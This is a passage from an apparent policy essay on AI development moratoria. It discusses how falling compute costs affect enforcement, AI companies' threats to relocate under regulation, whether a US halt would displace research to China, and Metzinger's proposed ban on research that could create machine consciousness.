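| 2030 | 4,400 | 22,500 |
| 2032 | 490 | 5,600 |
| 2036 | 6 | 350 |
| 2042 | Fewer than 1 | 5 |

At the faster rate, the run would fall below the size limit in the American leasing rule by 2032 and fit on the eight chips of the small experiment by 2036. At the slower rate, those dates would be 2035 and 2042. On eight chips, the run would take 100 days instead of two weeks. Metzinger's moratorium would still be in force at all of these dates. Neither rate is likely to stay constant for that long, and cheaper chips would make the dates earlier.

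The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A ban on training anything stronger than today's best model would therefore keep applying to very large sites for some years, until methods for matching that model needed far less compute. A ban on all training above a fixed capability would become harder to enforce each year as the compute required fell.

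For machine consciousness, nobody knows where the table should start. If it requires a model of frontier size, governments could find the work by looking for large data centres for perhaps another decade. If a small network with the right structure is enough, the work may already be as cheap as the experiment above. Metzinger's theory suggests the second possibility is serious, because none of his four conditions refers to size or intelligence, and he thinks a system of fairly low intelligence could suffer intensely.

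### Threats to leave and actual moves

In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September and later opened others in the EU, including in Paris and Brussels. The Act became law in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

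Altman was talking about offering ChatGPT in Europe, while OpenAI did its main research in San Francisco. Altman also made the threat while OpenAI was lobbying EU officials to ease the draft, and a company in that position gains from saying it might leave, whether or not it would.

OpenAI threatened something closer to relocation in August 2024, when it opposed a California bill on the safety of large AI models and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. California passed a narrower law in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

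Companies have withdrawn products more often than they have moved laboratories.

| Company | Action | Did research move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator | No |
| Meta | Withheld a model that handles images from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable rules | No |
| Anthropic | Barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models in 2025, on security grounds | No |
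| Manus, a Chinese start-up | Moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 | Yes, with about 40 technical staff |

Manus is the clearest case of relocation, but its incentive to leave China came from American limits on investing in Chinese AI and selling chips to China, not from a ban at home. It moved only part of its staff and dismissed most of its remaining staff there.

No leading developer is known to have moved its research out of a country because of that country's AI law. The laws so far have mostly required tests, documents and reports, which cost much less than rebuilding a laboratory. An outright ban on training would give companies a much stronger reason to leave, so their staying under milder rules does not show that they would stay under a ban.

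### Whether a partial halt only hands the work to others

Supporters of continued development argue that if one country stops, a less careful one will build the technology instead. The dispute became prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

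*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines American legislation instead. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would slow the use of AI to build its successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this "speed limit" to itself.

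Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a much stricter measure in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI systems that greatly surpass humans, along with some systems that might lead to them, and pause advanced development in the United States. It has not become law. By Amodei's reasoning, the ban would fail unless China also stopped, and neither government seems willing. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

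A US halt would displace AI research to China only if Chinese developers did more because Americans had stopped. The argument that others will do the work anyway is a different claim. If Chinese developers would train the same models whatever Washington did, the United States would lose its lead in a halt, but no work would move to China.

The 16-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute suggests how much more Chinese developers could do if American developers halted. If the Americans stopped using 16 units of compute and the Chinese doubled their one unit in response, the displacement rate would be one sixteenth, or about 6%, measured in compute. This low rate overstates how much a halt would achieve, because a Chinese developer could still reach the same capability later. An American halt would also leave many Nvidia chips without buyers at home, so the rate would rise if Washington let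 the company sell them to China.

Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. The American advantage in compute alone would imply a gap of about 13 months, but the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation from American models closes half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that if American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might barely change.

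This estimate assumes a delay in releasing models. A complete halt is a harder case, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the models Americans had already released. Chinese developers' compute is also growing, and they are closest to the United States in coding, which helps with AI research. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American compute would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. American companies would lose revenue, but Chinese companies would not necessarily gain it.

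It is also unclear how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington this question, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that if fear of China sets the standard, no lead will be large enough. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the assumption that any AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes which projects make money. He also points out that Amodei wants to write the rules of a race his own company is currently winning.

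Delay can be worthwhile even if others eventually do the work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. For machine consciousness, that time could be used to develop the theory of suffering that Metzinger wants, though he acknowledges that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first produces it.

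A frontier developer forced to build in a new country would need billions of dollars and several years, and some investors would refuse to pay. Moving a small experiment abroad would add little to its cost, so expense is much more likely to keep large training runs from moving than cheap research.

A halt in some countries also reduces the number of people who might create a machine that suffers. In Metzinger's argument each such machine counts, so preventing ten is worthwhile even if a foreign laboratory builds an eleventh. In a race to be first, by contrast, a rival's success cancels the benefit of holding back. However, software can be copied without limit, so one foreign team that made a profitable conscious system could supply the whole world, much as one stem cell line can supply many laboratories. Having fewer participants would then delay the first system without limiting the number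 of copies.

Some people would refuse to take part even if their refusal changed nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated this in 1973 with George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and probably work faster. Williams thought that a theory that tells George to accept ignores his integrity, because it treats his own actions as no more his concern than anyone else's. A country can reason the same way. Germany bars its scientists from deriving embryonic stem cell lines, although it cannot stop foreigners from deriving them.

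Supporters of a partial moratorium can use this reply whatever the displacement rate, but it doesn't show that a moratorium would reduce suffering. Suppose a researcher declines to run an experiment in which she would have watched for signs of distress and shut the system down if they appeared. If a colleague abroad runs it without doing so, the system is worse off than if she had run the experiment herself.
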